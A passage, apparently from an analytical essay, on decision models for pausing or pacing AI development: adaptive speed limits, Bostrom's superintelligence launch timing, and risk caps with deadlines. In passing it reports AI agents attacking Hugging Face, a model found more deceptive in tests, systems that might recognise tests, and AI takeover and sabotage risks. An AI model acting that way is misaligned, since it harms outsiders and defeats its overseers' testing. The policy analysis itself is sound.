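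Releasing to everybody may still be a mistake, because a smaller release might reveal just as much about whether the model is safe. Suppose a release to a share s of users would settle that question within a year, and that benefits and harm are proportional to the number of users. The company gains 10s in the first year, then has a 90% chance of expanding to everyone for a gain of 50 and a 10% chance of harm of 200s. The expected total is 45 − 10s, so a release to 5% of users is worth 44.5 and a full release is worth 35.

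The company should therefore choose the smallest release that answers the question, provided that harm shrinks with the number of users. One copy of a dangerous set of weights could be enough to cause the worst outcome, and a 5% release that risked the full loss of 200 would be worth only 25.5, so small trials suit a hosted service better than published weights.

Learning by doing also creates an incentive problem. In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) study a developer that learns privately as its research advances. If the possible harm is a rare catastrophe, each month without bad news makes the developer a little more optimistic, often just enough to continue. If the developer also bears only part of the harm, its threshold for halting is higher, and this optimism can keep it going when society would want it to stop.

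A tax on each unit of research does not reliably prevent this, and in the worst case the losses to society have no upper limit. A hard cap on research works better, with no extra charge for research below it, so that a developer that gets bad news has no reason to continue.

### A speed limit that follows the evidence

The 2026 model combines the two kinds of learning. Each year a firm chooses how far to scale up a technology, and it can never scale back. Knowledge about the technology depends on both the scale reached and the time that has passed. For example, a side effect may become visible only after many people have used a product for several years.

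Suppose that in the two-year example, a year of waiting has a 30% chance of revealing whether the model is safe, and that this chance rises steadily to 90% as the release grows to a fifth of users. If the company still doesn't know after a year, it releases the model to everyone, because doing so is worth 25 on average.

| Released in the first year | Chance of knowing after a year | Expected value |
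|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 30% | 31 |
| A fifth of users | 90% | 41.4 |
| Half of users | 90% | 39 |
| Everyone | 90% | 35 |

The best plan is to release the model to a fifth of users in the first year and to everyone in the second, unless the evidence shows that it is harmful.

An adaptive speed limit turns such a plan into a rule for a firm whose interests differ from society's. At each date the regulator caps the scale at the level she would choose if she controlled the technology herself and knew only what she knows now. The firm can choose any scale up to the cap without paying anything. New evidence changes how fast the cap rises.

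The first theorem is that, in the model, no other rule gives a better worst-case guarantee, whatever the firm may have learned privately and however its interests differ from society's. Koh and Sanguanmoo first show that if the firm knows no more than the regulator, no rule can do better than direct control, which gives 41.4 in the example. They then show that a better-informed firm never leaves society worse off than direct control would, because it departs from the plan only by going more slowly.

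Suppose the firm bears a tenth of the harm. Without a cap, it would release to everyone at once, since it expects a payoff of 53 from that and about 46 from the gradual plan. With the cap, it releases to a fifth of users. But if its own tests had already shown that the model was harmful, it would expect a loss and release to nobody. This is also best for society, since the regulator would not release a model that even a firm bearing so little of the harm would hold back.

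The second theorem is that, of the rules with this guarantee, the adaptive speed limit is the only one the regulator would never have reason to replace, provided the technology has a finite number of possible scales. She would be tempted to break a promise of full release after a year if the evidence turned bad, or a promise of a five-year freeze if it turned good. Payments to the firm for approaching the cap could lead it to keep scaling up despite private bad news, so she would later want to cancel them. The speed limit avoids these problems because each year's cap is what she would choose that year anyway, so she does not have to convince anyone in advance that she will keep her word.

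This result is compatible with the earlier advice to fix a stopping rule beforehand. The theorem is about a regulator who keeps wanting what is best for society, while that advice was for a manager who may give way to pressure.

The theorems also assume that the technology is either good or bad, that the firm always knows at least as much as the regulator, and that the firm is never more cautious than society would be with the same belief. There is only one firm, so no competitor gains a lead while it waits. The regulator must also be able to measure scale and enforce the cap. For AI it is not obvious what she should measure, since the number of users, the computing power used in training and the number of agents at work could each matter for a different danger. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how to enforce them.

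### Patches, pivots and silence

The speed limit works only as well as the regulator's evidence, and firms control much of that evidence. *Real Option AI* (Buhai, 2025) models a firm that privately observes the technical state of its product. The firm can patch the product, which is cheap and reversible, or pivot to a new direction, which is expensive and hard to reverse. It also decides how often to publish noisy measurements of performance and safety.

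If changing the publication schedule costs little, the firm's best policy is to stop publishing when it is close to a patch or a pivot, each of which has its own well-defined threshold. The model predicts fewer publications before a major reset than at other times. Debt does not affect when the firm patches but can distort pivots, and the size of the distortion depends on how hard the least reversible step is to undo.

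These predictions are theoretical, but they matter for the other models. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, society becomes more confident with every year in which nothing bad happens. If firms stop reporting just before their least reversible decisions, the absence of bad news is weakest as evidence when it matters most. A regulator could guard against this by requiring reports at fixed dates or by freezing the cap whenever reports stop.

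The distinction between patches and pivots also applies inside a research program. Correcting a faulty test is a patch, and a manager can do it on little evidence because she can reverse the change. Replacing the training method for the next model resembles a pivot. Everything after it will depend on the new method, so the change deserves more study beforehand.

### What a pause has to achieve

As the OECD's *Quasi-option value* points out, delay gains nothing if nothing can resolve the uncertainty, and the size of any gain is an empirical question. In the original example, where the first-year benefit is 10, waiting a year is worth 25 + 20h, where h is the chance that the wait reveals the truth. Releasing now is worth 35, so waiting is better only if h is above 50%. A company that proposes a pause should therefore be able to say what question it expects to answer and how likely it is to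 succeed.

A pause can also be worthwhile if it gives safeguards time to catch up, even if nobody learns anything from it. In an extension of their model, Koh and Sanguanmoo let a bad technology become good over time as people develop protection against it, which happens more slowly at larger scales. The adaptive speed limit is still the best rule. In the example, waiting a year for safeguards is better than releasing now if the safeguards cut the 10% chance of harm to below 6%. If they removed only a quarter of the risk, the company would do better to release now, and better still to find out whether it could add the safeguards after release.

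A complete halt also prevents some learning, because some faults appear only while a model is running. OpenAI kept smaller training runs going during its August pause partly for this reason.

In June 2026 Koh and Sanguanmoo judged that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments had been premature, since more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and people had learned a great deal from continued scaling. A month later OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The attack weakens the claim about harm but supports the claim about learning, because OpenAI learned about the danger by running the agents. Part of the harm fell on outsiders who had no say in the experiment.

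Reviewers do not always need a halt to learn more about a technology. If they could find a flaw just as quickly while the program ran, a pause would help only by preventing harmful or irreversible steps in the meantime.

### How much of a research program is irreversible

A company can restore a research program's files from a checkpoint and delete a model it has not released. It can also switch off a hosted product, although customers may depend on it by then. Published weights are the hardest of these to withdraw.

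Koh and Sanguanmoo treated research as irreversible, because people who have learned to build a bomb do not forget how. This is a strong assumption for a single program, where much of the knowledge may sit in code and data that the company can lock away. The assumption fits better once the result is public or rivals know that a method works. Actions that agents take outside the company, such as breaking into another firm's computers, cannot be undone.

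Whether to wait can depend on how hard the model is to withdraw. Suppose the company will find out in a year if its model is harmful, whether or not it goes ahead now. Let η be the chance that it cannot withdraw a harmful model after going ahead, and suppose that a withdrawal in time prevents all the harm. Going ahead is then worth 55 − 20η and waiting is worth 45, so the company should wait only if η is above 50%. An internal experiment with good checkpoints and no outside access might have an η of 10%, which makes going ahead worth 53.

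Irreversibility alone is a weak reason to halt a well-contained research program, but a strong reason to delay particular steps within it. These steps include publishing weights, giving agents internet access, and letting a suspect model generate training data for its successor without tracking where the data goes. A manager can hold them back while the rest of the work continues. But an experiment, like a deployment that can be rolled back, counts as reversible only if someone notices the fault in time.

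## Bostrom's model of when to launch superintelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) is the fullest attempt so far to calculate how long people should delay launching superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at almost every task. Launching it might kill everyone. If the launch goes well, Bostrom expects it to lead to medicine that cures diseases and reverses ageing. Until then, about 170,000 people die every day. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who can have a dangerous operation now or wait for a better surgeon and risk dying first.

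Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive today, which philosophers call a person-affecting view. He left future generations for later work.

### Launch now or never

Suppose that people must either launch superintelligence today or give it up for good. Without it, Bostrom assumes, the average person has 40 years left. After a successful launch, everyone's yearly risk of death would stay at that of a healthy 20-year-old today, about 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, it raises life expectancy when

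(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below 97.1%.

The limit depends heavily on the 1,400 years, and on how much better life would be afterwards:

| Life expectancy after launch | Same quality of life | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| 60 years | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |

All of these limits are far above the risks that people normally accept, but they apply only if waiting is impossible.

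### How long to wait

Now suppose that safety work reduces P, the chance that a launch would kill everyone, at a yearly rate k. After t years, P has fallen from P₀ to P₀e^(−kt). Let m be the yearly death rate while people wait, which is 1/40, or 2.5%.

Waiting a little longer has two effects. A share m of the population dies per year, and each of those people loses a chance 1 − P of a very long life. The survivors' risk from the launch falls by kP per year. Waiting is worthwhile as long as kP exceeds m(1 − P), so people should launch when the risk has fallen to

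P = m/(m + k)

With m = 2.5% and k = 50%, this level of risk is 4.8%. If the risk starts at 20%, it falls to 4.8% after about 2.9 years.

The rule ignores the value of the years people live before the launch, which is small compared with 1,400. Bostrom's full formula includes it and replaces m in the numerator with m minus the death rate after launch. He also expresses progress as the share of the risk removed each year. Removing half the risk each year corresponds to k = 0.69, so his waits are slightly shorter than those in the example.

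| Risk removed each year | Launch at, simplified rule | Launch at, full formula | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Wait if risk starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 71% | 69% | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | 19% | 8 months | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.5% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.1% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.9 years |

The level of risk at which to launch depends on how fast progress reduces the risk, while the starting risk affects only how long it takes to reach that level. Very fast and very slow progress both shorten the wait, as they do with reviews of software. When progress removes only 1% of the risk each year, people launch at a 69% risk of extinction because they would gain so little by waiting.

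Bostrom's paper summarises an earlier model by Binder (2021), in which it is best to launch when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the background hazard, m. If safety means the chance of a successful launch, 1 − P, its proportional rate of improvement is kP/(1 − P). Setting this equal to m gives the same result, P = m/(m + k).

The difference is that Binder's m measures a background hazard to humanity as a whole, which is probably much smaller than the rate at which individuals die. Suppose it is 0.1% a year and safety work removes 10% of the launch risk each year. People should then wait until the risk is below 1%, which takes 29 years from a starting risk of 20%. With Bostrom's 2.5%, the wait is eight months.

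### Impatience, better lives and caution

Bostrom then allows for people who care less about the distant future. Discounting later years by 3% a year reduces the value of a 1,400-year life, which favours waiting. With a starting risk of 50% and progress of 1% a year, the best wait rises from zero to 29 years.

If life after the launch would also be twice as good, the best choice in that case is again to launch at once. Large improvements in quality of life can make impatience a reason to hurry, because delay postpones the better life. But however good that life would be, the acceptable risk never exceeds the value given by the simplified rule with the discount rate added to m. At 50% progress a year and a 3% discount rate, this limit is 7.4%, so people who think a launch has a 20% chance of killing them should still wait.

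Most people would refuse a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them. Bostrom accounts for this caution with a typical value for risk aversion from health economics, which makes the best waiting times somewhat longer. But if the risk starts at 80% and falls by 1% of its current level each year, it is still best to launch eventually, in this case after 32 years, when the risk is 58%.

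The economist Charles Jones asked in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024) how long society should run an AI that speeds up economic growth but might cause extinction in any year. According to Bostrom's summary, the answer is highly sensitive to how quickly extra income loses its value. Suppose that AI raises incomes by 10% a year and carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction, and that a year of life today is worth six times a year's income. If each 10% rise in income adds the same satisfaction, society should run the AI for 40 years and accept a total extinction risk of 33%. If satisfaction instead approaches a ceiling, society might stop after four and a half years, at a total risk of about 4%. Jones also found that society should tolerate much more risk if AI lowers death rates too, the benefit on which Bostrom's model relies.

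### Going fast first and pausing late

Safety work may not progress at a steady rate. Bostrom separates the years before artificial general intelligence (AGI) is ready to deploy from a deliberate pause between then and launch. Researchers can study only weaker systems until AGI exists, but after that they can examine the real system and use it to help with the safety work. He therefore assumes rapid progress at the start of the pause, followed by a slowdown as researchers run out of easier problems.

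| Stage of the pause | Risk removed each year | Risk removed over the stage |
|---|---|---|
| First 3.6 months | 70% | 30% |
| Next year | 25% | 25% |
| Next five years | 5% | 23% |
| After that | 2% | No fixed end |

The first 1.3 years remove almost half of the risk, while the following five remove less than a quarter of the remainder. This produces the following best pauses, with the starting risk defined as the risk of launching immediately, and with safety work removing 5% of it each year until AGI arrives:

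| Starting risk | AGI ready now | AGI in 5 years | AGI in 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.6 months | 3.6 months | None |
| 20% | 1.3 years | 9 months | 3.6 months |
| 50% | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 11 months |
| 80% | 6.3 years | 2.2 years | 1.3 years |
| 95% | 6.3 years | 5 years | 1.3 years |

Many of these pauses last exactly until the end of a stage, because the gain from waiting suddenly drops there.

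If people can also reach AGI sooner, the best plan in Bostrom's model is often to hurry towards it and then pause. With a starting risk of 50% and AGI due in 20 years, the best plan is to build AGI immediately, pause for 1.3 years and launch 18.7 years before AGI would otherwise have arrived. At his rates of progress, the launch would have a 26% risk of killing everyone, compared with about 10% if people took the 20 years and then paused for 11 months. The slower plan does worse in his model because nearly 40% of people alive today would die during the extra years, and because discounting reduces the value of what the rest would gain.

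Bostrom summarises this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The advice depends on his assumption that safety work goes fastest once the real system exists. He gives no measurements of how fast safety work goes at each stage, but the events of 2026 offer a little support. For instance, OpenAI discovered some failures of its model for long tasks only when employees used it.

The plan also depends on people being able to pause when they reach AGI. If they hurried there and had to launch immediately, the risk would be the full 50%. After 20 years of ordinary safety work, it would be 18% even without a pause.

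The best length for a pause also depends on the death rate during it. With AGI ready now and a starting risk of 80%, the best pause is 6.3 years. If new medicine cut the death rate to its post-launch level before the launch, the best pause would be 18 years. If dangerous uses of AI doubled the death rate, the best pause would be 2.6 years. Bostrom thinks a sudden change at that point is more likely to be for the worse.

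### Launching on test results

These calculations assume that people know the risk. The version closest to the problem of hidden errors drops that assumption. When AGI first becomes available, its risk of causing a catastrophe is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%. Safety work then reduces the risk at the same rates as before.

Researchers run a test each time safety work has cut the risk by another 20%. A system with a current risk of r fails the test with probability r. The test therefore separates very risky systems from fairly safe ones, but does not reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk.

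The average risk starts at 50% and falls to 40% by the first test. Passing that test lowers the average to 24%, because more dangerous systems are less likely to pass, while failing raises it to 64%. If the system also passes the second test, the average falls to 13%.

The solution is a policy that specifies whether to launch for each date and belief about the seven risks, rather than a fixed launch date. Bostrom computes it by dividing time into steps of about 18 days and working backwards, as in Bellman's equation. If AGI is ready now, a system that started at a 1% risk launches after 1.4 years on average, one that started at 50% after 4.9 years and one that started at 99% after 8.9 years.

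To measure what testing adds, Bostrom compared this policy with the best fixed pause for people who begin equally uncertain but run no tests.

| Scenario | Average pause without and with tests | Average risk at launch without and with tests | Gain in expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI now, 5% progress in the five-year stage | 3.9 and 5.1 years | 22.9% and 20.6% | 3.6% |
| AGI now, 10% progress in that stage | 6.3 and 4.2 years | 15.4% and 16.9% | 3.0% |
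| AGI in 5 years, 5% progress throughout | 1.3 and 3.2 years | 20.2% and 17.3% | 1.3% |
| AGI in 20 years, 10% progress throughout | 0.30 and 0.25 years | 4.2% and 4.2% | 0.06% |

In the second row, testing makes launches earlier and slightly more dangerous on average, but it still helps because people no longer hold back systems that do well in the tests. A company therefore cannot judge its tests only by whether they lower the risk at launch.

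The gains are small partly because tests are rare. In the first scenario they take place after about two months, seven months, 1.7 years and six years, since each has to wait for more safety progress. Bostrom also points out that real tests, unlike those in his model, could show researchers what to repair.

When the model is applied to hidden errors, its most doubtful assumption is that any dangerous system can fail the test. A system might recognise the test or have a flaw that the test does not cover. If the test could detect only half of the risk, a first pass would lower the average to 34% instead of 24%. A manager who didn't know this would become too confident as the system kept passing, as would one relying on reviewers who cannot see some errors.

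### Whose interests count

Bostrom's paper drew many objections, especially to its exclusion of future generations. In *full speed ahead*, Haggstrom reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, which he finds abhorrent in the present circumstances. That reading fits Bostrom's advice for the years before AGI better than his advice for the pause that follows.

Commenting on the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit objected that counting life-years leaves out some of people's preferences, such as wanting their children to be happy and the world not to end. Bostrom replied that he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct, but that it may be part of a more plausible view. He added that concern for children favours a later launch, while concern for ageing parents favours an earlier one. He agreed that a wish for humanity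 to survive would need a separate analysis.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argued that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled humanity's future on a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom answered that governments spend much more on people alive now than on distant generations. Habryka agreed, but said that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction. Bostrom replied that it can still be worth working out what follows from a view that philosophers take seriously.

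I think Habryka's distinction matters more than the comparison of budgets, because even a modest concern for the future greatly changes the results. One commenter recalculated the waits for people willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of later generations. With a starting risk of 20% and progress of 10% a year, people who think only of themselves do best to wait eight months, which gives them a life expectancy of 1,120 years. People willing to give up a tenth of that can wait 11 years, by which time the risk of extinction has fallen from about 19% to 6%. For people willing to give up half, the wait was at least 28 years in every case the commenter considered.

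The best time to launch also differs among people alive today. Under the simplified rule, if the risk starts at 20% and halves every year, someone with 60 years left to live should want to wait about three years, and someone with 10 years left should want to wait about eight months. Bostrom concludes that the old, the sick and the poor should generally prefer an earlier launch, and that giving extra weight to the worst off shortens the best delay.

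### A 97% risk and 97% of people

Bostrom notes that P can also stand for the expected share of the population that dies when superintelligence launches. In the launch-or-never model, a 97% chance of killing everyone is therefore equivalent to certainly killing 97% of people and giving the other 3% very long lives. Almost everyone would reject certainly killing 97% of people, but anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should think it less bad than a 97% chance of killing everyone, because the survivors could have descendants.

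A defender could reply that killing 97% of people is worse than exposing everyone to the same risk, because it involves choosing victims or because the outcome is extremely unequal. Neither reason makes near-certain extinction acceptable. Bostrom's better defence is that the 97% describes life expectancy under a few assumptions, and that his analysis does not by itself support any policy. The objection also applies, less strongly, to his later models, some of which still lead to launches with a risk above 50%.

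The models also leave out some outcomes. Another commenter argued that people who control a superintelligence might hold everyone else in lasting servitude, which could be worse than death. Others objected that Bostrom never estimates how likely medicine is to extend life greatly without superintelligence. He agreed that such progress would justify a longer wait, and his calculation with a lower death rate shows how much longer. But without that estimate, nobody can say how much the possibility should lengthen the wait today.

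### Pauses that do harm

The models assume that one decision-maker can stop and restart AI development at will. Bostrom acknowledges that nobody has such control, and lists ways a pause could backfire. It might come too early, so people see no benefit and refuse to pause again when it would help. Work might move to less careful developers or into secret military programs. If computers and algorithms kept improving while development stopped, progress after the pause could be sudden and more dangerous.

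In the model, these are reasons k might be lower than people expect, or even negative, in which case waiting makes the launch more dangerous. Bostrom gives no probabilities for them. He also mentions possible benefits, such as more money for safety research even if a campaign for a pause fails.

Most of the harms on Bostrom's list come from government-imposed pauses. He finds it relatively attractive for a leading developer to use up its lead on extra precautions, because this requires no new regulator and ends when a competitor catches up. He estimates that any current lead is only a few months. The 2026 halts at OpenAI and Anthropic were voluntary pauses by developers, so much of his list does not apply to them.

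A temporary pause may also become permanent by accident. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who means to enter cold water but keeps putting it off for another minute. People who set a launch date can likewise postpone it each time it arrives. Committing to launch at a set level of risk makes postponement easier to notice, if someone measures the risk.

### Replacing deaths with another cost of delay

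A manager who has paused a research program is not usually weighing deaths against extinction, but she can use the same reasoning. In the first worked example, sound work was worth 10, a hidden error led to a loss of 60, and each month of delay cost 2. Suppose now that reviewers repair errors during the pause, so that the probability p of a serious error falls at a rate of k = 50% a month. Removing the error changes the result from −60 to 10, a gain of 70, so another month is worth about 70kp. She should resume when this equals the cost of delay, c:

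p = c/(70k)

This is 5.7% in the example.

| Starting p | Continue now | Pause until p is 5.7% | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.5 | Already below | Continue |
| 10% | 3 | 3.8, after 1.1 months | Pause |
| 20% | −4 | 1.0, after 2.5 months | Pause |
| 30% | −11 | −0.6, after 3.3 months | Abandon |

The manager's rule has the same form as the one in Bostrom's model, but she resumes only at a much lower risk, and gives up if the probability of an error starts above about 26%. In Bostrom's model, people lose the 40 years they would otherwise have had if the launch fails, and get 1,400 years if it succeeds. The manager is more cautious because an error here does six times as much damage as sound work does good, and she can abandon the program for a payoff of 0.

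A company can also become reckless if waiting reduces what it gains from launching. Suppose that the value of being first to launch halves every year, that the risk also halves every year, and that the company counts a catastrophe only as the loss of its prize. Then m and k are equal, and the company should launch at a risk of 50% under the simplified rule.

The rate k is the hardest number to obtain. The manager could plant errors, as software testers do, to get a rough estimate of k for those kinds of error. But in Bostrom's model, the risk falls because people work on the safety of one system. If the program keeps producing new models during the delay, the risk may rise, as it seems to have done with GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI's tests found more deceptive than the model before it.

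## Pausing when a rival keeps going

Bostrom's models and the adaptive speed limit leave out competitors. A developer that pauses while a rival keeps going loses some of its lead, and the pause may not reduce the danger if the rival launches the same kind of system.

In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to pace AI development, which means controlling when systems above a given capability arrive. About a week later, the AI Futures Project, a group of AI forecasters, published *How to pace the US frontier*, which proposes how the United States could begin on its own.

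### Ways to slow a leading laboratory

The simplest of the group's four options is a temporary pause, during which companies are barred from improving their most capable models, including those they keep for internal use. The government could enforce the pause by requiring companies to use all their computing power to serve customers. Companies might partly get around the pause by preparing training data in advance.

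In the longer term, the government could set minimum shares of computing power, for example 70% for outside customers and 25% for safety research. Inspectors would struggle to tell safety research from work that makes models more capable, so companies would have to publish the code and results from the safety share. A company that used this share to improve its own models would pay for the work and then give the results to its competitors.

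Alternatively, companies could do AI research using only models that finished training at least nine months earlier. This would slow progress most when each new model speeds up research a great deal. It would also delay the point at which a model could sabotage the research that produces its successor.

The AI Futures Project thinks the ideal rule, if a government could run it well, is a cap on risk. Independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the danger from each company's work, and the government would keep that danger below a limit, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month. Companies could then move quickly when the work was safe, and would have a reason to withdraw a model that misbehaved. But the estimates would rest on judgement, companies would pressure the assessors, and a government could use the estimates to punish a company it disliked.

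The group illustrated the cap with a calculation. Suppose AI takes 18 months at full speed to go from automating software engineering to outperforming top human experts at almost every cognitive task, with a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. The group guessed that a risk cap could lower that chance to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. With three leading companies, a 40% risk is roughly 1% per company per month. By comparison, American aviation rules allow a one in a billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

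The group replied to the objection that slowing down would let China win. It said the American lead is about four to eight months, but China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted, because much of its progress comes from copying them. American companies are also poorly protected against theft by foreign governments, so racing ahead might give China the same systems soon afterwards.

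### Danger from running a model and from advancing

In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that slowing the growth of capabilities could buy a year or two for aligning models, understanding what happens inside them and testing them. The economist Gan points out in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) that the value of the extra time depends on how much safety research reduces danger, which nobody has measured. He asks whether a government could promise both a cap on monthly risk and a limit on delay without that measurement.

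Gan's model covers the 18 months in the forecasters' example. Let F be the capability of the best model and v the speed at which it is rising. The hazard rate, here the monthly chance of catastrophe, is

λ = [h(F) + k(F)·v] × e^(−S)

The state hazard, h, is the danger of using a model of the current capability for a month. The step hazard, k, is the danger of moving up to a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet, and it depends on how far capability rises, not how long the rise takes. S is the stock of safety knowledge, such as methods for aligning and testing models. It reduces both hazards for every later model, and adding 0.69 to S halves them. Gan compares the state hazard to the danger of each day a climber spends high on a mountain, and the step hazard to the danger of each stretch climbed.

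Slowing down without learning anything therefore makes a catastrophe more likely, because the company takes the same steps and spends more months at each level. In Gan's scenario, holding capability research to 7.7% of computing power lengthens the 18 months to 30. If safety research achieved nothing, the delay would raise the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 80%.

### The value of another month

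Gan measures total danger over time with the cumulative hazard H, the sum of the monthly rates. The probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), so a 75% probability corresponds to an H of 1.386.

Suppose a company considers pausing for another month. Let A be the cumulative hazard still ahead of it. If a month of research removes a share g of that hazard, it saves gA. During the month, the existing model remains in use and adds its state hazard, w. The month is therefore worth

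gA − w

and the company should keep pausing as long as this is positive. Bostrom's rule weighs the same kind of gain against people who die while waiting, whereas Gan weighs it against the danger of the model that already exists.

With g at 8.6%, Gan's formulas give these values along the full-speed path:

| Month of the 18 | Hazard still ahead, A | Removed by a month's research, gA | Added by waiting, w | Value of the month |
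|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.386 | 0.119 | 0.002 | 0.117 |
| 6 | 1.344 | 0.116 | 0.005 | 0.111 |
| 12 | 1.229 | 0.106 | 0.018 | 0.088 |
| 15 | 1.048 | 0.090 | 0.051 | 0.039 |
| 17 | 0.661 | 0.057 | 0.183 | −0.126 |

The existing model is fairly harmless early in the period, when almost all the danger lies ahead, but by late in the period it is already dangerous and there is little left to protect. The value of a month falls to zero at about month 16.

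Research during a 12-month pause at the start lowers the hazard ahead from 1.386 to 0.493, a factor of 0.356. Waiting adds 0.018, which brings the total to 0.511. That corresponds to a 40% chance of catastrophe, compared with 75% without the pause.

Gan chose the value of g that produces this fall, so the fall is not evidence that pausing works. The forecasters had guessed that a risk cap would lower the risk to 40%, and he assumed that the cap was equivalent to a year's pause at the start. His own results build on that assumption. For example, the risk falls to 15% if the company moves its capability research staff and computers to safety work during that year and then develops its models at the original pace.

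### Keeping both a risk cap and a deadline

Gan sets the deadline at 12 months, roughly the time China would need to catch up with a leader that had halted. The deadline applies to every stage of development, so a company that fell 15 months behind schedule and later made up the time would still have missed the deadline. He sets the cap at a hazard rate of 0.0492 a month for three companies together, or about 1.6% each.

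Without any safety knowledge, the final model would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month, which makes a catastrophe within a month about 94% likely. This hazard is 57 times the cap, so safety research would have to halve it 5.8 times. Devoting all computing power to safety research speeds up learning only 2.74 times compared with the usual 5% share, because returns diminish. At that pace each halving takes 2.9 months, so the company needs at least 17.2 months of learning, whatever order it does the work in.

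The 17.2-month minimum fits within the 30-month deadline. But if safety research is less productive than Gan assumed, the minimum grows in proportion and exceeds 30 months once productivity falls below 57% of the assumed value. A government that cannot rule out such low productivity cannot promise to meet both the cap and the deadline, whatever rule it adopts.

To find a plan that keeps both promises, Gan uses the growth of computing power, which doubles every six months in the scenario. For the first year, the company does only safety research on its existing model. By then it has four times as much computing power, so it can repeat the original 18 months of development with an eighth of its computers instead of half, and use the rest for safety research. Every new model arrives exactly a year late. The plan keeps both promises if productivity is at least 0.69 of the assumed value. Between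 0.57 and 0.69, Gan can neither offer a plan nor rule one out.

The plan depends on early discoveries still working on later models. If half of that knowledge becomes useless along the way, the plan needs safety research to have a productivity of about 1.07, so it fails at the productivity Gan assumed.

A cap on monthly risk can also raise the total risk. Gan simulated a cap that slows development just enough to stay under the limit. If safety research is a quarter as productive as assumed, and the danger at full speed is still 75%, this cap delays development by 52 months and raises the chance of catastrophe by 20 percentage points. Each month is safer, but the added months increase the total risk. Even with the deadline, the monthly limit guarantees only that the total risk stays below 77%.

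### What customers give up

In the plan with a year of learning, customers receive nothing until month 30. They lose all the services they would have had in the first two years, but only 13% of the five-year value, because computing power and model quality grow so quickly that most of that value comes later. The risk of catastrophe is 8% if productivity is at the 0.69 limit and 2% if it is at the assumed value.

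If the government could be sure that productivity was at least the assumed value, a plan with a smaller loss for customers would be enough. The company would learn for 7.5 months, then give 21% of its computing power to capability research, 40% to safety research and 39% to customers. Customers would lose 4.1% of the five-year value, but still about half of the value from the first two years. The risk would be 8%, because this plan leaves no margin.

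Better evidence about productivity therefore reduces the sacrifice required for the same promise from 13% to 4.1%. A small trial that showed how much a month of safety research achieves would have a large value of information. The trial would also have to show whether its results hold for stronger models, which a company can test only as it builds them.

### When a later pause beats an early one

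In Gan's basic scenario it is best to pause at the start. Two changes favour a later pause. Stronger models may make safety research more productive, and knowledge gained late has less time to become obsolete before the most dangerous models arrive. Gan compared 12-month pauses that move capability research into safety work, starting from a risk of 75%:

| Productivity of safety research by the end | Knowledge that still works at the end | Best month to start | Risk if the pause starts at once | Risk at the best start |
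|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Three times higher | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Unchanged | Half | 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| Three times higher | Half | 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

Waiting makes a clear difference only when both changes apply, and then it lowers the risk by three points. When Gan assumed a full-speed period of 36 months instead of 18, the reduction in that case grew to six points, and the best pause started at month 26.

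The AI Futures Project wants most of the slowing to happen late, when AI systems can help with safety work, and Bostrom advises building AGI quickly and then pausing for the same reason. Gan's comparison suggests that slowing late is worthwhile only if safety research becomes much more productive and early knowledge fades.

A late pause also cannot undo a breach of the cap. With a cap three times looser than the scenario's (last row of the table), a 12-month pause works only if it starts between months 13.5 and 15.8. Before then, safety research is still too weak for a year of it to protect the final models. After month 15.8, the company will already have exceeded the cap. Under the original cap, no starting date works.

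An early pause can help a little even if nobody learns anything from it. Computing power keeps growing during the wait, so the company later passes through the most dangerous levels faster. In the scenario, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the risk by almost five points for this reason alone, while one that begins after month 12.8 raises it. These results hold only if advancing faster doesn't make each step more dangerous.

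### How much depends on the 75%

The 75% is a judgement that the forecasters gave "for the sake of example", and they said they were highly uncertain about it. Gan notes that the group Samotsvety Forecasting put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI at 25% by 2100, and that surveys of AI researchers report medians of 5% to 10%. He repeated his calculations with lower figures, assuming that a year's pause removes the same share of the hazard:

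| Risk at full speed | Risk after a 12-month pause | Matching cap per month, all companies |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 40% | 0.0492 |
| 25% | 10% | 0.0102 |
| 10% | 3.8% | 0.0037 |
| 5% | 1.9% | 0.0018 |

The productivity limits of 0.57 and 0.69 stay the same in every row, because Gan tightens the cap in proportion to the danger. If a government kept the original cap when the risk was only 25%, his formula would give a minimum learning time of about 10.5 months instead of 17.2.

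Customers also lose the same amount from a year's pause in every row, but the risk it removes falls from 35 percentage points in the first row to 3 in the last. Someone who accepts the whole model and puts the danger at 5% could still reasonably reject the pause.

### The fear of coming second

So far, we have treated the rival only as a deadline. If the rival can launch its own system at any moment, a company has to guess what the rival will do. Game theorists call this a pre-emption game, because each side may act early just to stop the other from acting first.

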